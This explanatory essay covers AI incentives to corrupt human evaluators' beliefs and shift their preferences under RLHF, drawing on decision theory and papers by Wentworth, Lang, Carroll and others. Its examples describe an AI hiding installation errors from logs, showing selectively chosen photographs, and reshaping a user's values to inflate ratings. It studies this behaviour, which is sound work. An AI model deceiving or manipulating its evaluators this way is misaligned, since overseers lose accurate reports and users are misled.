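# Corrupting a person's beliefs and changing their preferences as two distinct AI incentives

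## Beliefs, preferences and an AI that is judged by a person

Developers train many AI systems by having people approve or disapprove of the output, then adjusting the system so that approval comes more often. This works as long as approval follows from good results. But approval also depends on what the person thinks happened and how much they care about it. An AI that can affect either one can get more approval without producing a better result. AI safety researchers treat these as two incentives, one to corrupt a person's beliefs and one to change their preferences. Much of their work uses terms from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty.

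### States, beliefs and preferences

A *state* is one way the world might be. An *observation* is the information about the state that reaches the person judging it. In this literature, a *belief* is the set of probabilities a person gives to the possible states, each between 0 and 1 and together adding up to 1. For example, someone who looks at a grey sky might give rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.4.

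A *basic preference* is how good a person finds each outcome, with the facts about that outcome held fixed. Decision theorists write it as a number, the outcome's *utility*. A *derived preference* is a ranking of actions, and it depends on beliefs as well as on basic preferences. The expected-utility rule joins the two. The value of an action *a* is the sum, over all the states *s* it might lead to, of the probability of the state times its utility:

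EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. She thinks the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5 to her, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. If a new forecast lowers her probability of rain to 0.4, leaving the umbrella is worth 6, so she leaves it. Her derived preference has changed, but she dislikes getting wet as much as before.

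The encyclopedia also gives a version in which the probability of rain stays at 0.6 but the utilities change to 4 for dry and burdened, 2 for wet, and 8 for dry and free. Leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it. The better choice has changed even though the three outcomes are ranked as before, so utilities have to record the size of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. A change in either her beliefs or her basic preferences can therefore lead the walker to leave her umbrella at home.

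In classical decision theory, as the paper *Preference Change* describes it, a person's "extrinsic" (derived) preferences change when their beliefs change, but their "intrinsic" (basic) preferences never change. *Preference Change* disputes this view. The dispute matters because if real people's basic preferences never changed, no AI could gain by changing them, and only the incentive to corrupt beliefs would remain.

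### Mara's pond

Mara hires an AI to restore a pond. Living fish are worth 10 to her and a dead pond is worth 0. She cannot see below the surface. Honest work gives a 0.6 chance of living fish, so it is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Suppose a rival contractor offers a method that she thinks has a 0.5 chance. She values that offer at 5, so she prefers the AI. If she then reads something that raises her estimate to 0.7, she will value the rival's offer at 7 and switch, even though living fish are still worth 10 to her.

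The state Mara cares about is whether the fish are alive. For her this is a *latent variable*, a feature of the world that she has to estimate because she does not observe it directly. Her observations are the look of the water and whatever the AI tells her. Any rating she gives must therefore come from her estimate:

rating = 10 × (the probability Mara gives to living fish, after what she has observed)

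Even when Mara's observations are quite good, her rating of a single pond can be wrong. Suppose the water turns clear in 80% of ponds where the fish live and in 30% of ponds where they die, and that Mara knows this. With a 0.6 chance of living fish, she will see clear water 60% of the time. When she does, by the rules of probability her belief in living fish rises to 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8, and she rates the work 8. When the water is murky, her belief falls to 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.3, and she rates it 3. Her average rating is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6, which is what the work is worth on average. So a careful person's ratings are right on average if no one has tampered with the evidence. But in 12 cases out of 100 the water is clear and the fish are dead, and Mara gives an 8 to something she would value at 0 if she could see it, even though no one has misled her. An AI that could clear the water whether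 or not the fish lived would get an 8 every time.

### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) generalises the problem of the gap between what a person values and what they can judge. He imagines an AI that tries to learn a person's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds to rank. In one world, a genocide is quietly under way in an obscure country. The pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world equal to an otherwise similar one without a genocide. Perhaps a few pictures of other worlds include mass graves, most likely in photographs of news broadcasts, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may then learn that the person prefers genocides that stay out of the news.

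The example is based on a model of the person as an expected-utility maximiser whose picture of the world contains many variables, few of them directly observed. The person sees light and infers trees, cars and other people from it. People value these inferred things, and they care about how those things actually are, including the parts they will never check. For example, someone can want a man who went missing ten years ago to have lived happily, even if they never find out whether he did.

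Wentworth considers the obvious fix of letting the person rank the AI's possible actions directly, without the pictures. This would work for someone with unlimited time to think and an accurate model of the world that could represent everything the AI might do. But people cannot trace all the consequences of an action, their predictions are often wrong, and some actions have no counterpart in their models of the world, just as genetic engineering had none in a premodern person's.

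The pointers problem is the question of which things in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in a person's head, and how to build that correspondence into an AI's objective. Wentworth called it "the primary conceptual barrier to alignment right now". It has two parts. First, a person's estimate can differ from the fact. Second, the person's concepts may fit nothing in the world, or nothing in the AI's own model of it, as with Wentworth's example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy. Mara's fish in the pond example raise only the first difficulty, since everyone agrees what a living fish is, and that is the difficulty that matters for belief corruption.

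Several readers who replied to Wentworth's post saw no problem with the ghost example. If there are no ghosts, the AI has nothing to do for them, and at worst it wastes some effort. Others raised a harder case, a community whose reasons for honesty, diligence and not killing one's relatives all depend on keeping the ancestors' ghosts content. If these people stopped believing in ghosts, they would not know what to want, and might not trust their own first reaction. A reviewer argued that it is a mistake to model a person's picture of the world as fixed, because people learn, and that their values have to make sense under every picture they might come to hold.

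Another reader asked why language does not settle the matter, since a very capable AI will surely know what people mean. Wentworth replied that knowing is not enough, because the training signal also has to reward what the person means. Suppose an AI is trained with a reward for each press of a button, and its user promises to press the button in return for the design of a fusion generator. The AI may understand the request perfectly and still hand over a design with side effects that the user will notice only after pressing. A later commenter, citing GPT-4, thought that the problem of telling a machine what we mean had more or less been solved. The commenter has a strong case about understanding, and language models have improved a great deal since, but Wentworth's reply still holds because an AI that knows exactly what Mara means by living fish is still scored on her rating.

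The most fundamental objection here is that people value nothing beyond their own estimates. One reader suggested that we want our friends to be happy, and not merely to seem so, because we expect to find out in the end, so what we care about is what we will later believe. Another argued that human values are about appearances because deceived people are content. Wentworth gives an example that counts against both arguments. Someone pays to have their name engraved on a plaque on a spacecraft leaving the solar system, and a technician removes the plaque at the last minute. The customer will never find out, yet most people would say that the customer did not get what they paid for. Contentment under deception is also weak evidence, since a person who accepts a forged banknote is content but did not want a forgery. A reader who insists that the customer has lost nothing will find little wrong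 with belief corruption as such, but nearly all the work on the subject assumes the opposite.

The last doubts were about whether people have definite values at all. People claim to care about distant strangers but give them very little, which one commenter took as proof that they care more about their self-image. That inference is weak, because a choice shows only which option the person ranked first given their beliefs, and gives no evidence about their preferences over things they cannot affect. Another commenter held that there is no unique set of "true values" to find, only better and worse models of a person. Wentworth granted that human preferences may leave some options unranked, but replied that one could describe such a person as several maximisers at once, each with the same problem with latent variables.

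### Reward functions, policies and RLHF

A *reward function* is the rule that scores states or actions during an AI's training. It can be simple to write down, as in chess, where a program can receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A utility function describes what a person values, while developers use a reward function to shape the AI. The ideal reward function for the pond would give 10 for living fish, but nobody can compute it without draining the pond. The developers must therefore use something they can measure, and Mara's rating is the natural candidate.

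A *policy* is the rule by which the AI chooses its actions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a function that takes what the AI observes, possibly with some randomness added, and returns a decision. A policy for the pond might add lime if the water is acid and plant reeds if it is not. A chatbot's policy is the neural network that turns a conversation into the next reply. An *optimal* policy is one that gets the highest possible expected score. Training searches for policies that score well, but it may not find an optimal one.

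*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, is a common way of training chatbots when nobody can write the reward function by hand. The model produces two or more answers to the same request, and people pick the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks by giving each answer a score *r*. The predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is usually 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, generally with a penalty for straying too far from the original chatbot. No step measures the outcome itself, so if people prefer an answer because they wrongly think it correct, the reward model learns to score it highly.

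### What an incentive is

An AI has an *incentive* to do something when doing it would raise the AI's objective, which in Mara's case is her rating. Whether an incentive exists depends on both the objective and the situation, and one can work it out on paper before any AI exists.

An incentive to influence a particular variable can be defined more precisely. Everitt and colleagues use the example of a system that recommends posts to a user and earns a point for each click. The posts affect clicks directly, and they also affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. The second effect can be isolated by asking how often the user would click on the ordinary post if their opinions were those that a more polarising post would have given them. According to *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), to a first approximation, an AI can benefit from controlling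 a variable if changing that variable alone, in a way that one of the AI's decisions would change it, affects its score. This is called an *instrumental control incentive*. Mara's belief meets this condition because changing only what she thinks of the pond, while leaving the pond exactly as honest work would leave it, changes the rating.

An AI can have an incentive to influence only things it can affect. Mara may give higher ratings on sunny days, but an AI that cannot affect the weather has no incentive to control it, even though it would score better if it could. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) includes this restriction because incentives are supposed to help predict what an AI will do. (Causal influence diagrams are graphs of what affects what, including the AI's decision and its score.) The AI can also act on its incentive to influence Mara's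 belief either honestly or dishonestly, since an underwater film of living fish would raise her rating as surely as a false report would.

An incentive is different from an intention or an act. An *intention* is an AI's plan to bring about some effect, and an AI can lack one even where the incentive is strong. Suppose Mara's AI writes cheerful reports because they were rated higher than gloomy ones in training. The reports raise her estimate, but the AI need not represent her beliefs, let alone plan to change them. An *act* is what the AI does. An AI may never act on an incentive, because it is not capable enough to find the higher-scoring behaviour or because its developers have blocked it. It may also mislead Mara by mistake, with no incentive to do so. The theorems in *Agent Incentives* are about optimal policies, so they are most informative about systems that are good at getting high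 scores. Finding an incentive therefore doesn't show that a particular AI intends or has done anything wrong, but it gives developers a reason to change the objective, which they can do without first settling what, if anything, the AI intends.

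## Two ways to earn a better rating without a better outcome

An AI that has failed to restore Mara's pond can still get a good rating from her by changing either her beliefs or her basic preferences.

*Belief corruption* means making a person's beliefs less accurate in a way that raises their rating of the AI. It does not include leaving Mara too gloomy about the pond, which doesn't raise her rating, or showing her an underwater film of living fish, which raises her rating but makes her beliefs more accurate. "Less accurate" means further from the true chance than her belief would have been without the AI's interference, so Mara's honest mistake about clear water over dead fish does not count. Belief corruption does not require a lie. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who tries to stop another person from boarding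 a plane by telling them about recent crashes that really happened.

A *preference shift* is a change that the AI causes in a person's basic preferences. The definition doesn't mention the rating, because an AI might change what someone wants by accident, or even in a way that lowers its rating. The AI has an incentive to cause the shift only if the shift would raise its rating. A preference shift isn't necessarily bad, since a good music teacher changes what pupils want to listen to.

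*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* compares three accounts of how a person's preferences change. In the first, the classical view, only new information changes them. In the second, changes in the person's prior beliefs also play a part. The third also lets their fundamental desires change, so it is the only one that allows preference shifts. The second is still useful for understanding belief corruption, because an AI can mislead Mara about what her evidence means as well as giving her bad evidence. She knows that the water turns clear in 30% of ponds where the fish die. If the AI persuaded her that the figure was 5%, clear water would raise her belief that the fish are alive to 0.48 / 0.50 = 0.96 instead of the correct 0.8.

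There is some recent experimental evidence for preference shifts. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations with a chatbot shifted people's moral values in a chosen direction and that the change lasted. The measures included ratings of immorality and punishment, which also depend on what a person believes about an act and its effects. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people's moral judgments changed than that their basic preferences did.

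*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction with the example of a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might lead this person to believe that the site is degraded scrubland when it is a forest with endangered species. Or it might leave their understanding of the facts intact and pressure them, without their noticing, to accept that economic needs override environmental protection. The paper adds a third failure, in which the person understands the facts and values the forest, but the public comment they ask the AI to write doesn't express their view. This failure doesn't help an AI earn a better rating, because a person whose beliefs and values are intact will mark the comment down when they read it.

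### The pond with numbers

Suppose the AI skips most of the work, and the chance of living fish falls to 0.1. By Mara's values, the result is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, compared with 6 for honest work.

The AI could send Mara photographs of fish swimming in the pond, choosing only ones from the first few days after stocking. She assumes the AI did the work properly, so she starts with a belief of 0.6 that the fish are alive. She also assumes the photographs are recent, and thinks she is six times as likely to receive such pictures if the fish are alive as if they are dead. This takes her odds from 3 to 2 up to 9 to 1, a belief of 0.9, and she rates the result 9. Her reasoning is sound given what she assumes about the photographs, but she is wrong about how the AI chose them.

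The AI could instead spend months showing her dark, still pools and praising their calm, until she values a dead pond at 8. She still values living fish at 10. If the AI then truthfully tells her that the chance of living fish is 0.1, she rates the result 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. By the values she had when she hired the AI, the result is still worth 1.

Raising the value Mara places on a dead pond from 0 to 8 changes her preferences only if a third outcome is possible. If living fish and a dead pond were the only possibilities, she would rank every gamble between them as before, because a higher chance of living fish would still be better. Suppose she could also fill in the pond and lay a lawn, which is worth 5 to her throughout. At first she would choose the lawn over a dead pond, but after the shift she would keep the dead pond.

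### Where the extra points come from

Write *p* for the true probability of each state, *b* for Mara's belief, U for her original utilities and U′ for her new ones. Her rating is Σ b × U′, and the original worth of the result is Σ p × U. The link between them is Σ p × U′, which is what the result would be worth by her new values if she knew the true probabilities. Adding and subtracting this quantity gives:

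rating − original worth = Σ (b − p) × U′ + Σ p × (U′ − U)

The left-hand sum, the belief term, is zero when Mara's beliefs match the true probabilities. The right-hand sum, the preference term, is zero when her utilities have not changed. The split is this report's own arithmetic, not a result from the literature.

With the photographs, the belief term is (0.9 − 0.1) × 10 + (0.1 − 0.9) × 0 = 8, which is the whole gap between 9 and 1. With the changed values, the preference term is 0.1 × (10 − 10) + 0.9 × (8 − 0) = 7.2, which is the whole gap between 8.2 and 1.

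| What the AI does | Rating | Worth by her original values | Belief term | Preference term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work (average) | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Selected photographs | 9 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Changed values | 8.2 | 1 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Both | 9.8 | 1 | 1.6 | 7.2 |

When the AI changes both Mara's beliefs and her preferences, the split between them depends on the order of the calculation. The formula above measures the belief change with her new utilities, which gives a belief term of 1.6 and a preference term of 7.2. One could equally measure the belief change with her old utilities and the preference change with her false belief, which gives 8 and 0.8. The total is 8.8 either way. The two splits differ by an interaction term, Σ (b − p) × (U′ − U), which here is −0.8 × 8 = −6.4, and no fact about Mara determines which of the two changes it belongs to.

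Once Mara hardly minds a dead pond, deceiving her about the fish gains the AI only 1.6 points, so each trick makes the other less worthwhile. But the two tricks can also reinforce each other. If the AI had raised the value Mara places on living fish from 10 to 20 and left a dead pond at 0, the same photographs would gain it 16 points instead of 8. An AI therefore gains more from faking something if it first makes people care more about it.

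Formal models of the subject tend to omit one of the two terms or merge them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) keeps the evaluator's reward function fixed and lets her ratings depend on what she believes has happened, so only the belief term can differ from zero. When that term is positive, it matches what the paper calls the overestimation error, the apparent value of the result minus its true value. The paper uses this error to prove when training on feedback will reward misleading her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) merges the two terms by letting the reward function change with the person's "cognitive state", which can include beliefs and emotions as well as preferences.

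Carroll and Foote's paper acknowledges this drawback. It describes as strange the idea that a reward function has changed when only beliefs about the world have, but current methods of learning rewards from feedback do not separate the two. The paper suggests that one could score outcomes as the person would evaluate them under correct beliefs. In the pond example, this would cut the rating that the photographs earned from 9 to 1. It would not lower the 8.2 that Mara gives the dead pond after her values change, because her beliefs in that case are already correct.

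### When the facts change her mind

An AI can also reverse what Mara wants done by telling her the truth. Suppose the pond overflows into a stream, and the fish she asked for are invasive. She values living fish that harm nothing at 10, a dead pond at 0, and living fish that escape and drive out the stream's native fish at −5. She had never considered that the fish might escape. The AI tells her, truthfully, that the chance of this harm is 0.9 if the fish live. Living fish are now worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5 to her, so she cancels the order.

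Mara's derived preference has reversed, but the three outcomes are worth the same as before. Her earlier verdict was mistaken, since she valued living fish at 10 when by her own standards they were worth −3.5. Nobody had deceived her into that error of 13.5, and the warning corrected it. The AI may still have had a selfish reason to give the warning. Mara would now prefer a botched restoration to a successful one, which helps an AI that has botched the job. But her beliefs have improved and her basic preferences have not changed, so this is neither belief corruption nor a preference shift.

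Dietrich and List (2011) argue in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* that learning does not adequately explain every preference change. They give the examples of a capitalist who survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity, and of a racist who gives up his racism after bonding with a new neighbour. They think it unsatisfactory to put such changes down solely to information learned from the crash or the neighbour. One can always keep the underlying preferences fixed by adding finer distinctions between outcomes. The Mara who likes a dead pond, for instance, might always have valued rest and simply learned that still water is restful. But the resulting list of outcomes becomes unnaturally complex. This argument is about which explanation is more plausible, so it does not prove that basic preferences change. Still, the two pond cases clearly differ, because the warning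 about the invasive fish gave Mara a fact that she lacked, and the months of dark pools need not have given her any.

### How the two differ

If the misled Mara learned how the AI had chosen the photographs and that the true chance was 0.1, her rating would fall from 9 to 1. The Mara with changed values already knows the chance, so telling her again would leave her rating at 8.2. Even if she drained the pond and found every fish dead, she would give it an 8. She might reconsider if she learned why the AI had shown her all those dark pools, but that fact about her own history would give her a reason to distrust her new taste without showing that the taste is wrong. Showing someone the facts is also a less reliable test with real people, because they hold on to false beliefs despite good evidence. Whether an observer could use the test to tell if someone's beliefs or values had changed is a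 harder question.

Beliefs can also be checked against an external standard. The fish are alive or dead whatever Mara thinks, and someone with a net can find out which. No one can check in this way whether a dead pond is worth 0 or 8. The usual substitute is to ask what a person would want under ideal conditions, for example if they knew more and thought faster. Carroll and Foote doubt that anyone could put a person into such a state, or that a person has a single "true reward function". A philosopher who believes in objective values would reply that some preferences, such as a taste for cruelty, are mistaken. That may be correct, but it gives little help in deciding what a pond is worth, and developers would have to agree on the objective values before training an AI on them.

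The two also differ in who can complain. After the photographs, Mara wants what she wanted at the start, so once she discovers the truth she has a complaint by her own present standards. After the preference shift, she has no such complaint, though her earlier self would have objected. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks for fast food. If the assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would then be satisfied with a result that might have horrified her earlier self.

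The example doesn't specify how the assistant soothed Alice. If it persuaded her that fast food was harmless, the later Alice also has a complaint, which she will make when her doctor corrects her. If it made her care less about her health, the later Alice has no complaint that she would recognise. But the earlier Alice doesn't automatically have the better claim. People outgrow some preferences and are glad of it, and a rule that always sided with the earlier self would hold them to whatever they wanted first.

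Repairing a corrupted belief is simple in principle. The AI, or someone else, gives Mara accurate information and then restores the pond or compensates her. She can say when the repair is complete. Information will not undo a preference shift, and changing her back would be another shift, this time against her current wishes. Restoring the fish would please both the earlier and the later Mara, since both value living fish at 10. But the change from a dead pond to living fish is a gain of 10 for the earlier Mara and only 2 for the later one. If the repair required her to give up something she values at 5, the earlier Mara would accept and the later one would refuse.

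### Cases that fit neither definition neatly

Fear can affect beliefs and preferences at once. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* mentions graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which tell smokers nothing new but are not clearly manipulative. A smoker who sees one might raise their estimate of the risk, find the same risk harder to bear, or just feel sick for an hour and then smoke again. Carroll and Foote's paper questions whether passing states should count as changes in a person's reward function. Someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another, for example, but still likes breakfast. However, an effect that lasts an hour can still change an AI's rating if the person gives the rating within that hour.

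Attention is harder to classify. Dietrich and List model each option as a list of features, of which only some, the *salient* ones, affect a person's preferences at a given time. Under conditions they set out, the utility of an option is the sum of the values of its salient features:

u_S(x) = Σ v_j(x_j), summed over the features *j* in the salient set S

They use the example of choosing between an SUV and a small car. Suppose, for illustration, that the SUV scores 8 for convenience and 2 for energy efficiency, and the small car scores 5 and 9. A buyer who thinks only about convenience picks the SUV, 8 to 5. When efficiency also becomes salient, the small car wins, 14 to 10, even though the buyer already knew that SUVs use a lot of fuel.

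An AI could use the same mechanism on Mara by talking about the new stonework whenever she is about to give a rating. Her ranking of outcomes would change with no change in her beliefs, so this would be a preference shift by the definition. Yet she would value each feature as much as before, and a friend's question about the fish might bring back her old verdict. Whether her basic preferences changed depends on whether they consist of the ranking or of the values behind it. The political scientist William Riker, whom Dietrich and List cite, argued that a clever politician can win support this way, by changing which issues voters have in mind.

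Framing can change Mara's rating without changing her probabilities or her utilities. For example, an AI could tell her that six in ten ponds treated like hers keep their fish, or that four in ten lose them, and she might rate the two descriptions differently. In that case her rating no longer equals her expected utility, an assumption on which the split into two terms depends. Carroll and Foote's paper gives an example of how this assumption can mislead. A method that learns rewards by assuming people choose well may infer that an unskilled chess player is trying to lose.

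Pressure can have a similar effect. Sharma and colleagues call a value judgment "inauthentic" when it departs from the person's values, which they take to be deep principles that hold across situations. A person can make such a judgment without their values changing. Some of the users they studied sent messages that an AI had drafted and later regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". Their regret suggests that they still held their own values, which they would not have after a full preference shift.

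Habit can produce approval without judgment. Changing the default on organ donor forms changes how many people register, partly because of inertia and partly because departing from a default takes effort. If Mara's contract with the AI renews automatically every spring and she never gets round to cancelling it, a developer who counts renewals as approval will credit the AI with a success, even though neither her beliefs nor her preferences have changed. But after several years, her habit may become a preference if she grows so used to the dead pond that she would miss it.

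Beliefs about oneself are the hardest case to classify, because they can be about one's own preferences. Sharma and colleagues found assistants that endorsed users' grandiose claims about their spiritual identity. Someone who comes to believe they have a sacred mission has acquired a false belief and is also likely to start wanting different things. In a milder case, the AI tells Mara that she never cared much about fish and only ever wanted somewhere peaceful to sit. At first this is false, as her old diary, full of notes about the fish, would show. But if she believes it for long enough and arranges her garden and her evenings around it, it may come true, and the diary would then show only what she used to want.

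## How feedback from a person who sees only part of the picture rewards misleading them

Lang and colleagues isolate belief corruption by keeping the evaluator's preferences fixed. The evaluator sees only part of what the AI does and has to infer the rest.

### The evaluator and the log

The main example is an AI that installs software on a user's computer. It first installs the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card, which is worth 1 point to the evaluator. It can then stop, or it can try to install CUDA, the Nvidia software that lets other programs run calculations on the card. A working installation adds 10 points and a failed one takes away 5. The AI can attempt CUDA normally, which records any errors in a log, or it can add an instruction that discards error messages. The evaluator may dislike concealment, so a hidden failure loses a further *r* points.

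The person giving feedback reads only the log. An *observation function*, O, maps each sequence of events to what she observes. If the AI installs CUDA successfully, the log shows it whichever command the AI used, and a failure under the normal command leaves an error message. But if the AI stops after installing the drivers, or fails to install CUDA and discards the error message, the log shows only the driver installation.

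The evaluator's belief, B, gives a probability to every sequence of events that could lie behind a given log. For this silent log, the only number needed is p_H, the probability that the AI hid a failure. If p_H is 0.5 and *r* is 1, she values the silent log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

Lang and colleagues use the usual RLHF formula to predict which of two logs she will choose. Because she does not know the true values, they use the values she expects given her beliefs. The training process, however, treats her choices as if she had seen everything. It therefore assigns a value of −2 to both stopping and hiding a failure, when the true values are 1 and −5.

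Write G(s) for the true total value, or *return*, of a sequence of events *s*. The value the evaluator expects after seeing the log is then

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over the sequences s′ that she thinks possible

The true worth of a policy, J, is the average of G over the sequences that the policy produces. Its apparent worth, J_obs, is the average of G_obs over the same sequences. Lang and colleagues prove that if the same state always produces the same observation and the evaluator makes unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF treats the policies that maximise J_obs as optimal. The result also holds for direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the AI on people's choices without a separate reward model.

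The table shows the values of the paper's formulas when CUDA has a 0.5 chance of installing successfully, p_H = 0.5 and *r* = 1.

| After installing the drivers, the AI | True worth J | Apparent worth J_obs | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

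Standard RLHF selects a policy that hides errors because it looks best to the evaluator, even though logging them is better. The AI gains from hiding errors as long as the evaluator values a silent log above an open failure, which is worth −4. That holds whenever p_H, the probability she assigns to a silent log concealing a failure, is below 5 / (5 + r), or about 0.83 in this case. She can therefore be fairly sure that a silent log conceals a failure and still reward the AI for concealing it.

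The AI gains from hiding errors only because she does not know its policy. If she knew that it always attempted CUDA and always discarded the errors, she would conclude from a silent log that a failure had been hidden. She would value the log at −5, and the apparent worth of hiding would fall to its true worth of 3. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J for any evaluator who knows the policy and reasons perfectly, just as Mara's ratings of her pond were right on average when nobody had tampered with the evidence. They call these conditions unrealistic, and training makes them harder to meet because it keeps changing the policy. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that a person could keep accurate beliefs about a changing AI if she also knew the rule by which it changes, but someone paid to compare chatbot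 answers knows neither the policy nor the rule.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

When the evaluator values a sequence of events too highly, its *overestimation error* is G_obs − G, and otherwise it is 0. When she values the sequence too low, its *underestimation error* is G − G_obs, and otherwise it is 0. Ē⁺ and Ē⁻ are the average overestimation and underestimation errors over the sequences that a policy produces.

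Lang and colleagues then compare a policy with a reference policy, usually one that is truly optimal. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its Ē⁺ and J_obs are both higher than the reference's. It shows *overjustification* if its Ē⁻ and J are both lower, meaning it reduces the evaluator's underestimation but performs worse. Hiding errors is deceptive inflation relative to logging them, because it raises the average overestimate from 0 to 1.5 and the apparent worth from 3.5 to 4.5.

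Their central result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that a given state always produces the same observation. Suppose π* is truly optimal but does not maximise J_obs, and π_obs maximises J_obs but is not truly optimal. Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The proof rests on a simple identity. For each sequence of events one of the two errors is zero and the other is the size of the gap, so for every policy

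Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ = J_obs − J

π_obs looks better than π* but is worse, so J_obs − J is larger for π_obs. That gap equals Ē⁺ − Ē⁻, so π_obs must have a higher Ē⁺ or a lower Ē⁻. A higher Ē⁺ along with its higher J_obs meets the definition of deceptive inflation, and a lower Ē⁻ along with its lower J meets the definition of overjustification. In the table, moving from logging to hiding raises J_obs by 1 and lowers J by 0.5, so the gap grows by 1.5, all of it from extra overestimation.

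This argument requires only two policies, one of which looks better than the other but is worse, so it also covers an AI that training has not made perfect. But the theorem gives no estimate of how often such pairs of policies exist or how large the damage is. Overestimation by itself also doesn't show that training has gone wrong. In one case that Lang and colleagues construct, the best available action looks better than it is because the evaluator confuses it with another action that usually fails but would have a better result if it succeeded. In another, the AI picks a poor action that looks worse than it is.

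### When informing costs too much

Overjustification matters because it informs people in a way that leaves them worse off. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who has an hour a week with an advisor. The student could explain the week's work in fifteen minutes and spend the rest of the hour discussing what to do next. If the student instead spends the whole hour on past work, the advisor will know more about that work, but they will have no time left to plan.

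An evaluator who is too suspicious can cause the same problem in the software example. Suppose the chance of installing CUDA successfully is only 0.1 and p_H is 0.9. The AI should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1. But stopping produces a silent log, and the evaluator is nearly certain that a silent log conceals a failure, so stopping appears to be worth −4.4. Trying CUDA and logging the errors is worth −2.5 and appears so to the evaluator, while trying it and hiding the errors appears to be worth about −2.9. Standard RLHF therefore selects the logged attempt, which will probably fail and serves only to show the evaluator that the AI isn't hiding a failure.

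Changing the evaluator's level of suspicion would not fix this. When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, stopping is the best policy, yet it always looks worse to her than a hidden attempt. This is because both can leave a silent log, but the hidden attempt sometimes ends in a visible success. Low suspicion leads to hidden failures, and high suspicion leads to futile attempts.

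In Lang and colleagues' other example, the AI has installed Python and can now try to install NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. Success adds 5 points and failure subtracts 1. The default command logs only errors, so a success leaves nothing in the log. A verbose setting records everything, but the evaluator does not want to read the long log, so a success in that setting earns *r* fewer points. With a 0.5 chance of success and *r* = 1, an attempt with the default command earns 2 points on average, a verbose attempt earns 1.5, and stopping earns 0.

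What the AI learns depends on p_D, the probability she gives to a quiet success when the log is silent. If p_D is 0.1, a silent log looks worth only 0.5 to her. The quiet attempt then looks worth −0.25 and the verbose one still looks worth 1.5, so the AI learns to fill the log with detail she would rather not read, which is called overjustification. If p_D is 0.9, a silent log looks worth 4.5, and the AI learns to do nothing, because an attempt might produce a visible error. The AI switches between these behaviors at p_D = 0.3.

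The case in which the AI does nothing also shows a weakness in the definitions. Doing nothing is deceptive inflation, since the evaluator overestimates it by 4.5, but it also meets the formal definition of overjustification. The evaluator slightly undervalues a quiet success, at 4.5 instead of 5, and an AI that never installs NumPy never produces one. The average underestimate therefore falls from 0.25 to 0, and the true value of the AI's behavior falls too. Yet the AI has not informed the evaluator of anything, so the formal definition is broader than the idea of giving up too much to inform someone.

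The evaluator cannot always solve this problem by rating differently. Lang and colleagues prove this with an example of three actions, restated here for Mara's pond. The AI can use a method that always clears the water but kills the fish. It can do honest work, which keeps the fish alive but occasionally fails to clear the water. Or it can leave the pond murky. Mara sees only whether the water is clear. If her choices favour clear water, the AI will use the method that always clears it, and if they favour murky water, it will leave the pond murky. No consistent preference between clear and murky water would lead it to do honest work.

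### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Developers could try to correct the training process instead, by telling it what the evaluator can see and what she infers. Suppose they knew exactly what she believes on seeing each log. They could then look for a return function that explains her choices given those beliefs. Theorem 5.2 describes how much they could learn from unlimited comparisons. Every return function that fits her choices has the form

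G̃ = G + G′ + c

Here *c* is a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. G′ can be any function that is a sum of rewards for individual states and averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every log. Because of the zero average, adding G′ never changes her choices. Lang and colleagues call the set of such functions the *ambiguity* and write it ker B ∩ im Γ, where B stands for her beliefs and Γ for the operation that turns rewards into returns. If the set contains only zero, her feedback determines the return function except for the constant.

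This happens in the NumPy example. We can work out that stopping after Python adds 0 using only logs that leave the evaluator in no doubt. If p_D is 0.9 and she values the silent log at 4.5, a quiet success must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5.

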